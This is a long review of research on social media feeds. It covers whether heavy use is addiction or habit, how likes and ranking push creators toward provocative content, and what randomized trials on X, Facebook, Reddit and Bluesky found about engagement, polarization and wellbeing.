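Most of the evidence on reward learning concerns posting rather than scrolling. Researchers have often been able to collect millions of posts with their dates and like counts, but usually only the company knows how long someone watched each clip. Most people watch far more than they post, and a viewer's main reward is the clip itself, but no record shows how much she valued it.

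*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the few experiments on watching. In the first, 95 people repeatedly decided whether to do an effortful task to earn time on TikTok or, in another session, on Netflix. They were about equally willing to work for either, although they liked TikTok less. The theory of drug addiction predicts a gap between wanting and liking because wanting grows, but the gap in this experiment came from weaker liking.

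The second experiment compared 122 people who said they were addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. Participants worked for ordinary TikTok and for a silent, greyscale version. Addicts should be more likely than other people to keep working for a reward after it has lost its appeal. The self-described addicts were not, and if anything they responded more to the change. They also enjoyed ordinary TikTok more than the others did. None of the three measures (wanting, the gap between wanting and liking, and persistence) correlated with scores on a standard addiction questionnaire.

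These results count against a close resemblance to drug addiction, but not decisively. The comparison with Netflix gave only weak evidence that people want the two equally. In the second experiment, people found the grey, silent version much less pleasant but on average were just as willing to work for it. Perhaps everyone was acting partly out of habit, whether or not they felt addicted. Or the measure of wanting, which reflects a general readiness to accept offers, may not have been sensitive enough to detect the change. If so, it could also have missed a difference between the groups. Gunschera and colleagues did not test other features of addiction, such as strong reactions to cues or trouble holding back.

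Other recent work on short video consists largely of theory and questionnaires. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* (2026) proposes that unpredictable rewards and effortless swiping make it harder to stop, especially for people who are tired, bored or distressed. It warns against treating features such as autoplay as addictive in themselves. *Short-form video reward expectancy, study-session fragmentation, and self-reported deep-work impairment* found that students at King Saud University in Riyadh who expected quick rewards from short videos also reported more interrupted study sessions. The students were surveyed only once, so they may instead have turned to videos because they found it hard to study.

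The best evidence that habit affects watching is still Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's finding that people continued to use their apps less after they stopped being paid to cut back.

### The dispute over addiction

The main diagnostic manuals do not include social media addiction, although they include gambling disorder, so a behaviour can qualify without a drug. The criteria for drugs include continuing despite knowing the harm and repeatedly failing to cut down, and some heavy users of social media would say these describe them well.

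Researchers usually measure social media addiction by adapting questionnaires about drugs. The most widely used, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has six questions, each scored from one to five. They cover whether people are preoccupied with social media, use it to change their mood, need more and more of it, feel bad without it, let it interfere with their lives, and relapse after trying to cut down.

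Such scales can produce very high estimates. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* classed 18.3% of 720 young people in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh as addicted because they scored at least 24 out of 30. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* cites an overall figure of about 24% among social media users. That many people probably do not have a condition comparable to dependence on alcohol or heroin. The average score in the Indian study was 19.4, less than one standard deviation below the cut-off, so a slightly different cut-off would have given a very different number of addicts. There are no agreed criteria for deciding which cut-off is right.

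Gunschera and colleagues note that high scores on the questionnaires predict poor mental health better than time spent on social media does. They suggest that the questionnaires may measure distress, or a feeling of having lost control, and they stress that people who feel this way deserve help whatever the cause. They worry that treatments designed for drug addiction, such as complete abstinence, may not suit these people.

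Those who prefer to talk about habit point out that much ordinary behaviour is automatic. *Media mastery and digital devices* cites an estimate of 40%, and describes media use as ranging from deliberate choices to automatic responses. On this view, someone can spend hours on a phone without meaning to and still not depend on it. *From Binge Scrolling to Problematic Technology Use* offers some support, since automatic scrolling in its survey data had no significant link with bad outcomes once the analysis accounted for whether people felt out of control.

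*Digital Being* replies that sceptics about addiction pay too little attention to design. It argues that platforms offer far more novelty and approval than life offline, using features based on research into reward and methods from the gambling industry. The evidence for the claim about gambling methods is patchy, as the slot-machine comparison shows. But the broader point about design does not depend on that claim, because companies can exploit habits as well as addictions. Turner and colleagues call habits a possible vulnerability in these settings because they can lead people to spend time in ways that conflict with their own goals.

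Some of the disagreement comes from using "addiction" to mean several things. A doctor diagnosing a disorder needs to know how badly the behaviour disrupts the patient's life. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's test is based on what people would choose in advance, so a feature can count as addictive even for people whose lives are going well. When families sue platforms for addicting their children, the argument is partly about what the designers knew. A nurse who opens an app forty times a day without deciding to, and wishes she didn't, might not have a disorder in the doctor's sense, but she would still have a reasonable complaint if the app's makers had tested dozens of ways to get her to open it.

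## How writers and publishers learn to provoke reactions

Likes can change what people post as well as how often they post. This matters most for people who want an audience, an income or political influence, because ranking determines how many people see their work. They notice which of their own and other people's posts spread, and make similar ones.

Some of the shift towards provocative content happens without anyone learning to provoke. If someone who posts clips about repairing clocks quits because few people watch, while someone who posts complaints about nurses continues because many do, the average clip becomes angrier even though neither has changed their style.

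Switching to a chronological feed doesn't remove posts written to provoke reactions. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, and 20 of them have learned to write provocative posts because most of their readers use the ranked feed. If those 20 post three times a day and the other 30 post once, the 20 provocative accounts produce two-thirds of the posts in the user's chronological feed. Those writers would change what they post only if enough readers switched for them to notice.

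### Rewarding outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied whether people express more moral outrage after others reward it. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They used 26,000 labelled tweets to train software to recognise it, then ran the software on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018, and the rest about a passenger whom officers dragged off an overbooked United Airlines flight in 2017.

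When the likes and shares on a person's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The analysis controlled for how much people tweeted, their number of followers and the feedback on their other tweets. The effect is small. Someone who usually writes ten outraged tweets a week would write about ten and a quarter. If each further doubling had the same effect, even ten times the usual feedback would raise the number to eleven at most.

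The association was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they already knew what their followers liked. It doesn't prove that likes cause outrage. The team checked for events that affected everyone on a particular day, but a story that angers one circle of friends for two days could produce the same pattern.

Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network. Nine of the 12 tweets expressed outrage in one group's feed, and none did in the other's. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and tried to earn as many likes as possible.

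In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes. People who had seen an outraged feed chose an outraged tweet first by odds of about five to one, while most people who had seen a calm feed first chose a neutral one. Both groups chose outrage more often as they received likes, and the calm-feed group changed more. In the second experiment, tweets earned more likes when they matched what was normal in the network, and people in calm networks learned to post calm tweets.

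The participants chose from ready-made tweets and had an incentive to collect likes. The experiments show that people can work out what a network rewards, but not that they would change their own tone to get likes. A professional whose income depends on reach has an incentive similar to the participants', while someone chatting with friends does not.

### What headline tests found

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, became famous for spreading stories through social media. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising ones on readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on records of 22,743 of these tests. It analyses the 12,448 that varied the headline, which included 53,699 headlines and drew about 2.8 million clicks. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the researchers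 could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

Each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%, while each positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0%. Since the average click rate was 1.39%, one negative word would add roughly three clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. Other differences between headlines can matter much more. In one test, the most successful headline had a click rate of 0.92% and the least successful 0.21%. It would take about 65 extra negative words, at 2.3% each, to produce that ratio.

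Words associated with sadness raised clicks, while moral language and words associated with joy or fear lowered them. The result for anger was unclear. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private, whereas sharing shows a person's views to others, which may explain the apparent conflict with the research on outrage. A publisher who watches clicks may therefore learn different lessons from one who watches shares.

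Matias (2024), who helped to publish the Upworthy archive, reported that a technical fault may have spoiled the random assignment in 22% of its tests. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, found that headlines with both negative words and references to group identity raised the click rate by 9.9%. But all these analyses use the Upworthy archive, so they can't show whether readers of other sites behave the same way.

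The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms. It finds no average effect of negative wording, but large differences between platforms. In accompanying experiments, readers who wanted credible information tended to see negative wording as manipulative, while it could appeal more to readers who wanted enjoyment.

Observational findings also conflict. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson et al., 2024) found that people were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles from four American and British news sites. But *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), which examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, found that negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and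 13% fewer comments than other posts. There was no clear overall difference in shares.

Unlike the headline tests, these two studies compare different stories. A report of a flood may get fewer likes than a football result simply because people hesitate to "like" a flood. The evidence suggests only that negative wording helps some publishers with some readers. A publisher can test its own headlines to find out whether negative wording helps it.

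### When clickbait and quality rise together

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) shows why clickbait and good work can increase together. In its model, creators compete to have the platform show their content. They can improve quality, which viewers like, or add tricks that viewers dislike but that raise engagement. Viewers will put up with some tricks if the content is good enough, and they skip anything that would leave them worse off.

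Suppose a video made with no effort is worth 1 to a viewer. Each unit of quality adds 1 to that value and each unit of tricks subtracts 1, but a unit of either adds 1 to engagement.

| Video | Quality | Tricks | Value to viewer | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good, no tricks | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mediocre, many tricks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Good, many tricks | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

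A platform that ranks by engagement puts a mediocre video with clickbait above a good video without it. If clickbait takes no effort or money to add, every creator who wants to rank highest adds it until viewers are barely willing to watch. Viewers tolerate more clickbait in better videos, so the best videos also have the most of it. Viewers gain nothing from any of these videos, because the clickbait cancels out the benefit of their quality.

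Now suppose the platform picks at random from all the videos that viewers are willing to watch. Creators no longer gain from effort or tricks, so they post plain videos, each worth 1. Viewers are better off, even though the videos are of lower quality. Picking at random would not have this advantage if plain videos were worth nothing to viewers. Viewers who tolerate more clickbait than others may also keep some of the benefit if creators limit it to avoid losing everyone else.

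Making tricks more expensive can lower quality. Suppose a unit of quality costs 1 and a creator will spend up to 4 to win. If tricks are free, the creator can afford 4 units of quality. If a unit of tricks costs 0.5, the creator can afford only 2.3, because the rest of the money goes on the accompanying tricks. The viewer gains nothing in either case.

Immorlica and her co-authors found the predicted link between quality and tricks in a collection of tweets, although they had to use rough proxies for both. For example, Derek Muller, who makes long science videos for his YouTube channel Veritasium, argued in *Clickbait is Unreasonably Effective* (2021) that even good videos need enticing titles and thumbnails to attract viewers.

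The model probably understates the harm of engagement ranking by assuming that viewers never watch anything that leaves them worse off, which is doubtful when content is hard to stop watching. It may overstate the harm in another respect by assuming that creators care only about winning viewers and take no pride in their work.

### Hostile comments bring clicks

Readers also supply content by commenting on posts, and a page's owner can often choose which comments other people see. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, studied the effects with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first advertised posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. The posts drew 13 comments per 1,000 people reached in strongly Republican areas and 8 per 1,000 in strongly Democratic areas, although reactions such as likes were rarer in the Republican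 areas. Supportive comments stayed at around 3 per 1,000 everywhere. Only about one in ten comments contained any information.

They then showed one of the adverts to just over a million other users. It appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each, chosen at random. Software hid any new comments so that participants couldn't influence each other.

Visible comments made people about 19% more likely to open the post. What the comments said didn't affect this, because Facebook shows their text only after someone opens the post. Opposing comments increased combined likes, comments and shares by 43%, and clicks on the organisation's link by 15%. Supportive comments had no clear effect on either.

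These percentages are increases from very low rates. With about 264,000 people in each group, the opposing comments brought roughly 24 more interactions and 90 more clicks. The difference between opposing and supportive comments remained statistically significant under a stricter test, but its exact size is uncertain. All the posts were progressive, so the results might differ for conservative posts.

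Most of the extra interactions supported the post, perhaps because sympathisers wanted to defend it. The opposing comments were no more toxic on average than the supportive ones, which suggests that disagreement can draw a response without abuse.

In a separate survey experiment with about 3,900 people, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. A page owner who looked only at engagement would not see the loss of support, and would have a reason to leave such comments up because they made each click about 15% cheaper. Donati and Song had asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible rather than to seek engagement. On an ordinary feed, the ranker might show the post more widely because of the extra activity.

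### Getting paid for reactions

Some platforms pay creators according to how people respond. In 2023, X began giving creators a share of the revenue from adverts shown among the replies to their posts, so starting an argument could directly earn them money. In late 2024, it switched to paying them for engagement from its subscribers.

*Rage bait* is content designed to make people angry so that they will respond. Oxford University Press chose the term as its word of the year for 2025. Winta Zesu, who plays an arrogant model in her videos, told the BBC in 2024 that she had earned $150,000 the year before, and that her most popular videos got millions of views because of hateful comments. Marianna Spring reported in the BBC's *How X users can earn thousands from US election misinformation and AI images* (2024) that some users said they earned hundreds or thousands of dollars from such posts.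 These accounts show that provocation can pay, but not how many people do it or whether they would post differently without the money.

Payment also rewards content made to attract sympathy or admiration. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One such image was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (2024), Jason Koebler of 404 Media described the business behind these pages, including one creator who had reportedly earned $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves.

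Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a post, and they may also help publishers choose between them. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) has models predict which of two Upworthy headlines attracted more clicks and describe the kind of reader whose clicks produced the winners. If such predictions were accurate enough, a publisher could discard weak headlines before any reader saw them.

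*An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a system that automates more of the process. It finds popular topics, writes guides to AI tools and drafts the posts that advertise them. A person approves the outline and the finished material. Twice a week, software analyses how people responded to earlier posts and rewrites a file of rules the system must follow next time. Each post's score is the sum of its reactions, three times its comments and twice its shares.

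In the first analysis, posts that opened with a contrarian claim scored 1.83 times the average, so the system made such openings its default. But that analysis covered only 16 posts in total. If four equally good styles of opening had each appeared in four posts, and the standard deviation of the scores had equalled their mean, the highest-scoring style would have scored about 1.5 times the average by luck alone.

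In the second analysis, which covered 20 posts, contrarian openings still scored highest, but only about 1.3 times the average, which had itself fallen by a third. Hernandez and colleagues could not tell whether readers had tired of the posts, the platform was showing the posts to fewer people, or the topics were less interesting.

The score was also a poor measure of provocation, because the posts asked readers to comment with a keyword if they wanted the guide. The most successful post had 1,711 comments, which accounted for nine-tenths of its score. The guides are practical tutorials, and the project did not measure whether readers learned anything from them.

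The system therefore doesn't reliably show that contrarian openings work, but it is good evidence that a small team can automate the cycle of writing, measuring and revising. A later version produced each guide for about $1.35 in computing and research costs. Someone with other aims could remove the approval steps and use similar software to find which insults bring the most replies.

### Provocation without a ranker

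Publishers were using bad news to sell papers nearly two centuries before software ranked feeds, so ranking software did not start the practice. The *New York Sun*, which cost a penny when it started in 1833 and relied on advertising, built its readership with crime and police-court reports. In 1835 it published a series of invented articles about life on the moon.

Many creators succeed without provoking anyone. Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown has millions of subscribers for its patient explanations of mathematics, and some podcasts hold large audiences for three-hour conversations. Ranking by watch time can help such work because interested people stay longer. These examples show that depth can attract an audience, but they don't show how many careful creators gave up because too few people saw their work.

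Provocation can also become less effective over time. Upworthy's click rates fell considerably over the period the archive covers, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new. Once every publisher copies a trick, readers may learn to ignore it, although publishers can then test for another.

Feeds have made the feedback faster and more precise. The *Sun*'s editor could count the copies he sold each day but had to guess which story had sold them. Upworthy's editors could compare several headlines for the same story and see which one got the most clicks. Anyone who posts on a large platform now gets a count of responses to every post, usually within minutes, and can adjust the next post accordingly.

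## What experiments on real feeds have found

Researchers can test a ranking algorithm on real people by collecting the posts it picks for them and asking them about each one. They can also change people's feeds at random and compare how the groups feel and behave some weeks later. Until recently, researchers outside the company that runs the feed usually needed its help for this. Browser extensions now let them work without that help, though mostly with people who read their feeds on a computer.

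### What a ranker adds to a feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; peer-reviewed version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. An extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had picked for each person, while a cover hid them from that person. At the same time, the team fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in shuffled order. Some people took part more than once, so the team had 1,730 pairs of lists.

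The tweets the ranker selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. Among political tweets, 62% of those the ranker selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% showed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. The language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and produced a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend on participants misreading the tone.

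Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, after reading the tweets the ranker selected, and slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. Milli and colleagues had correctly predicted that people would feel happier, but they had also expected them to feel less angry. They made both predictions because Twitter tested its rankers partly on whether users came back.

The chronological feed contains only accounts that people chose to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference. But more than half of the political tweets in that feed were also angry. Ranking raised the number of angry tweets from about five to about six in every ten political tweets.

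Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, got results that seem to point the other way. In late 2023 they followed 243 users of X for three weeks. After a week of ordinary use, each person spent one week with only the ranked feed and one with only the chronological feed, in random order. The ranked feed contained less news. That news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources, and agreed less with the reader's politics. The team had predicted the opposite for extremity, reliability and political agreement.

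The two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues rated the publishers of the news that tweets linked to, while Milli and colleagues asked about the tone of the tweets. A furious tweet can link to a sober report from a moderate publisher. The ranker may also have changed between February and the end of the year.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred X users would have seen in the chronological feed and in the ranked one, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 21%) and from entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). Entertainment gained more of the feed than activists did, although most research on X's ranker concerns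 politics.

### Do people want what it picks?

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Overall, people rated the ranker's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets.

Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranker would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time for political tweets. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the ranked feed had increased the time people spent on the site. The ranker therefore increased use while barely improving people's ratings of the tweets they saw, and the political tweets it showed them were ones they wanted less.

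In the ranker's defence, the overall rating was still positive, which suggests that people liked its non-political choices enough to outweigh the political ones. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is a tiring and unusual way to read a feed.

The team then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the ranker's.

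Nearly all of the drop in partisan tweets, however, came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People who choose their own political reading may therefore build an echo chamber, hearing mostly from those who agree with them.

The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranker had already selected, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell much further and the echo-chamber effect disappeared. But nobody used either feed, so the simulation can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or kept coming back.

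In a trial on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, a more diversified feed showed people less toxic and morally outraged content than a feed based on engagement, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). After an election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The choice of feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared.

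### Does hostility pay?

The usual explanation for an angry feed is that hostile posts get more responses. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) supports this, finding that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and reactions, above all the angry face. However, the study analysed existing posts and did not change what anybody saw.

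*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day trial that 1,256 users of X completed during the American election campaign in July and August 2024. They used an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, such as contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and approval of political violence. The team counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

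One experiment let participants use their feeds as usual for three days, then moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. That half saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the other half. A second experiment added about 11 hostile posts a day to some people's feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%.

Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, visits, posts, replies, likes or reshares. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

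This counts against the claim that hostility always increases engagement, and it suggests another way for hostile posts to become more common. Before the changes, about 32% of the posts participants saw were political and a third of those were hostile, so hostile posts made up almost 11% of the feed. Suppose a ranker ignored tone but raised the political share by half, to 48%, because political posts get responses. Hostile posts would then make up about 16% of the feed, even if each was no more engaging than a calm post on the same topic.

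The finding of no effect on engagement is uncertain because the trial was small. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and people who saw fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Both differences are in the direction expected if hostility increases engagement, but they could be due to chance.

The team's final paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), also qualifies the early result. According to ScienceBlog, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw.

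Time spent also fell in a longer trial. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week trial, completed before the end of 2022, in which a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users. Software classed as toxic 6.6% of the content people would otherwise have seen. The trial had 742 participants, according to a co-author's account in ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025).

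People who had toxic posts removed from their feeds spent less time on the three sites, read less and saw fewer adverts, and their own posts became less toxic. They also used other social media more, so some of the lost time went to competitors. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic posts made people curious. Curiosity could explain why hostility affects time spent more clearly than it affects likes or reshares, since a curious person may read many replies to a hostile post without liking or resharing any.

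Hostility seems to help a company hold people's attention in some settings, but hostile posts don't reliably outperform others on every measure of engagement. A ranker that weights reading time heavily would favour them more than one that weights likes.

### What better news would cost

In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) estimated what a platform would lose by promoting reliable news. He studied Reddit's largest politics forum, where people share and comment on news articles, and measured quality using credibility ratings for each publisher.

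To model the forum, Moehring needed to know how much a post's position affects the number of comments it gets. This is hard to measure because posts near the top are usually there because they are easy to comment on. But Reddit had made its ranking code public, so he could recalculate each post's score. Two posts swap places when one's score passes the other's, even though their scores are still almost identical. By comparing posts just before and just after such swaps, he found that moving from second place to first increased comments by about 44%.

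He then used the model to predict what would happen under other rankings. If Reddit personalised the order to maximise comments, people who usually commented on credible publishers would continue to do so, while those who usually commented on less credible ones would see and discuss even more of them. An average across all users would hide this widening gap between the two groups.

A ranking designed to maximise comments on credible news would reduce total engagement by 5.0%. A compromise would reduce it by 2.0% and raise the average user's share of engagement with credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain. The first part of the improvement therefore requires giving up less engagement than the rest. A company would lose about as much engagement by giving up personalisation, but the quality of people's news would hardly improve.

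A 2% loss is small for a forum but large for a company that celebrates a gain of 0.15%. The estimate comes from a model, not a live trial, and assumes people would share the same articles whatever the ranking. A credible article isn't necessarily rewarding either, because people can argue as pointlessly under a report from a respected newspaper as under a rumour.

### Switching the ranker on and off

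Gauthier and colleagues ran the largest independent trial of X's ranker. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The team randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to use it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters of them had used the ranked feed before the trial and the rest the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of switching the ranker on and of switching it off.

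Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased people's engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed reduced it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Neither change had a significant effect on wellbeing.

Among people who switched the ranker on, wellbeing fell by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error running from a drop of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.04. The harm could therefore be as large as the benefit researchers have found from quitting Facebook. The group that switched the ranker off was about three times as large, and its results suggest that seven weeks of a chronological feed would improve wellbeing by at most about 0.03 standard deviations.

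Switching the ranker on moved people's views in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all these questions. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change. Switching the ranker off changed none of these views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those activists' posts still appear when these users later switch to a chronological feed. At the end of the trial, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranker on contained 28% more posts by conservative activists than the feeds of people who never had. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed before the trial may also react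 differently for reasons the surveys did not capture.

The best-known trial of a chronological feed is reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, but on both apps they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

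The trial gives only limited support to the conclusion many people drew from it, that ranking has little influence on politics. It only tested switching the ranker off, and doing that on X had no effect either. It also compared chronological feeds with an unusual version of Facebook's ranker, because Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

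Piccardi and colleagues did find that people's feelings about the other party changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, those feelings warmed by about 2 points when people saw fewer hostile posts and cooled by about 2.5 when they saw more. These results are compatible with those of the trial with Meta, though an expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain saw them as a direct challenge to it. A chronological feed still contains any hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, while the extension moved nearly all hostile posts out of sight.

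### Moods during and after use

Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys in the feed, asking people about their mood as they read. When the extension pushed hostile posts down, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4. When it added hostile posts, anger and sadness rose by similar amounts. Calm and excitement did not change in either experiment.

In the survey after the trial, people shown more hostile posts and people shown fewer both reported much the same emotions over the previous week as their control groups. Either the anger faded soon after people closed the app, or it was too small a part of their week for them to remember. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding on wellbeing, since a feed can make someone cross for ten minutes every day without changing how satisfied they are with their life.

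In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that people felt worse after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. Their extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, in one group of users during the 2024 campaign and in another outside it. Among 664 participants, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with people who saw their usual feeds or lost the same share of posts at random. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

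Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which the researchers think happened because the extension cut people off from their friends. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit, where most users read posts by strangers. The extension hid any post that it predicted a third of readers would call toxic, which could include a friend's swearing or a cousin's angry post about the council. People also rated themselves less favourably compared with others, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour to compare themselves with.

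The result deserves caution because it comes from a working paper with a fairly small sample, and the effect is larger than those found for giving up Facebook entirely. Hiding less than a tenth of a feed is unlikely to matter more than losing all of it. But the effect went in the same direction in both periods and was still there after twelve weeks, which casts doubt on the idea that a less toxic feed must be better for its reader.

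### Leaving altogether

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay randomly chosen people to close their accounts for a few weeks. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections raised people's subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations.

A much larger trial took place before the 2020 election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

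This table compares those results with results from the trials that changed a feed. A positive number means people felt better. Each team used its own questions, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| What changed | Period | Effect on wellbeing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks | 2018 | +0.09 |
| Leaving Facebook for six weeks instead of one | 2020 | +0.06 |
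| Leaving Instagram for six weeks instead of one | 2020 | +0.04 |
| Switching X's ranker on for seven weeks | 2023 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Switching X's ranker off for seven weeks | 2023 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Hiding toxic posts for six weeks | 2024 campaign and another period | −0.15 |

An effect of 0.06 is small for any one person, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. It is also an average, so some people may benefit a lot while others miss their friends.

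Deactivating an account also removes much more than the ranking algorithm. People lose birthday reminders, messages, holiday photographs and the habit of checking, and they gain time. Facebook's early history suggests that the site can affect mental health without ranking. Research by Braghieri and others, cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, found that mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations as Facebook spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Facebook didn't introduce its news feed until September 2006, so ranking can hardly have caused most of that decline. The researchers attribute it largely to students comparing themselves unfavourably with one another.

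### One person's feed and everyone's

Each of these trials changed the feeds of a few hundred or a few thousand people, while millions of other users' feeds stayed the same. The trials therefore measure what happens when one person's feed changes, which can differ greatly from what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 posts by the accounts someone follows are hostile, because the writers have learned that ranked feeds reward hostility. The ranker favours these posts, so 25 of every 100 posts the person sees are hostile. If researchers move this person to a chronological feed, the number drops to 20. But if nobody used a ranked feed, the same writers might produce only 10. The full effect of ranking would then be 15 posts in every 100, but the trial detects only 5. If the harm depends on how many hostile posts people read, such a trial could easily find no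 effect on wellbeing even when the full effect was three times as large as the part it could measure.

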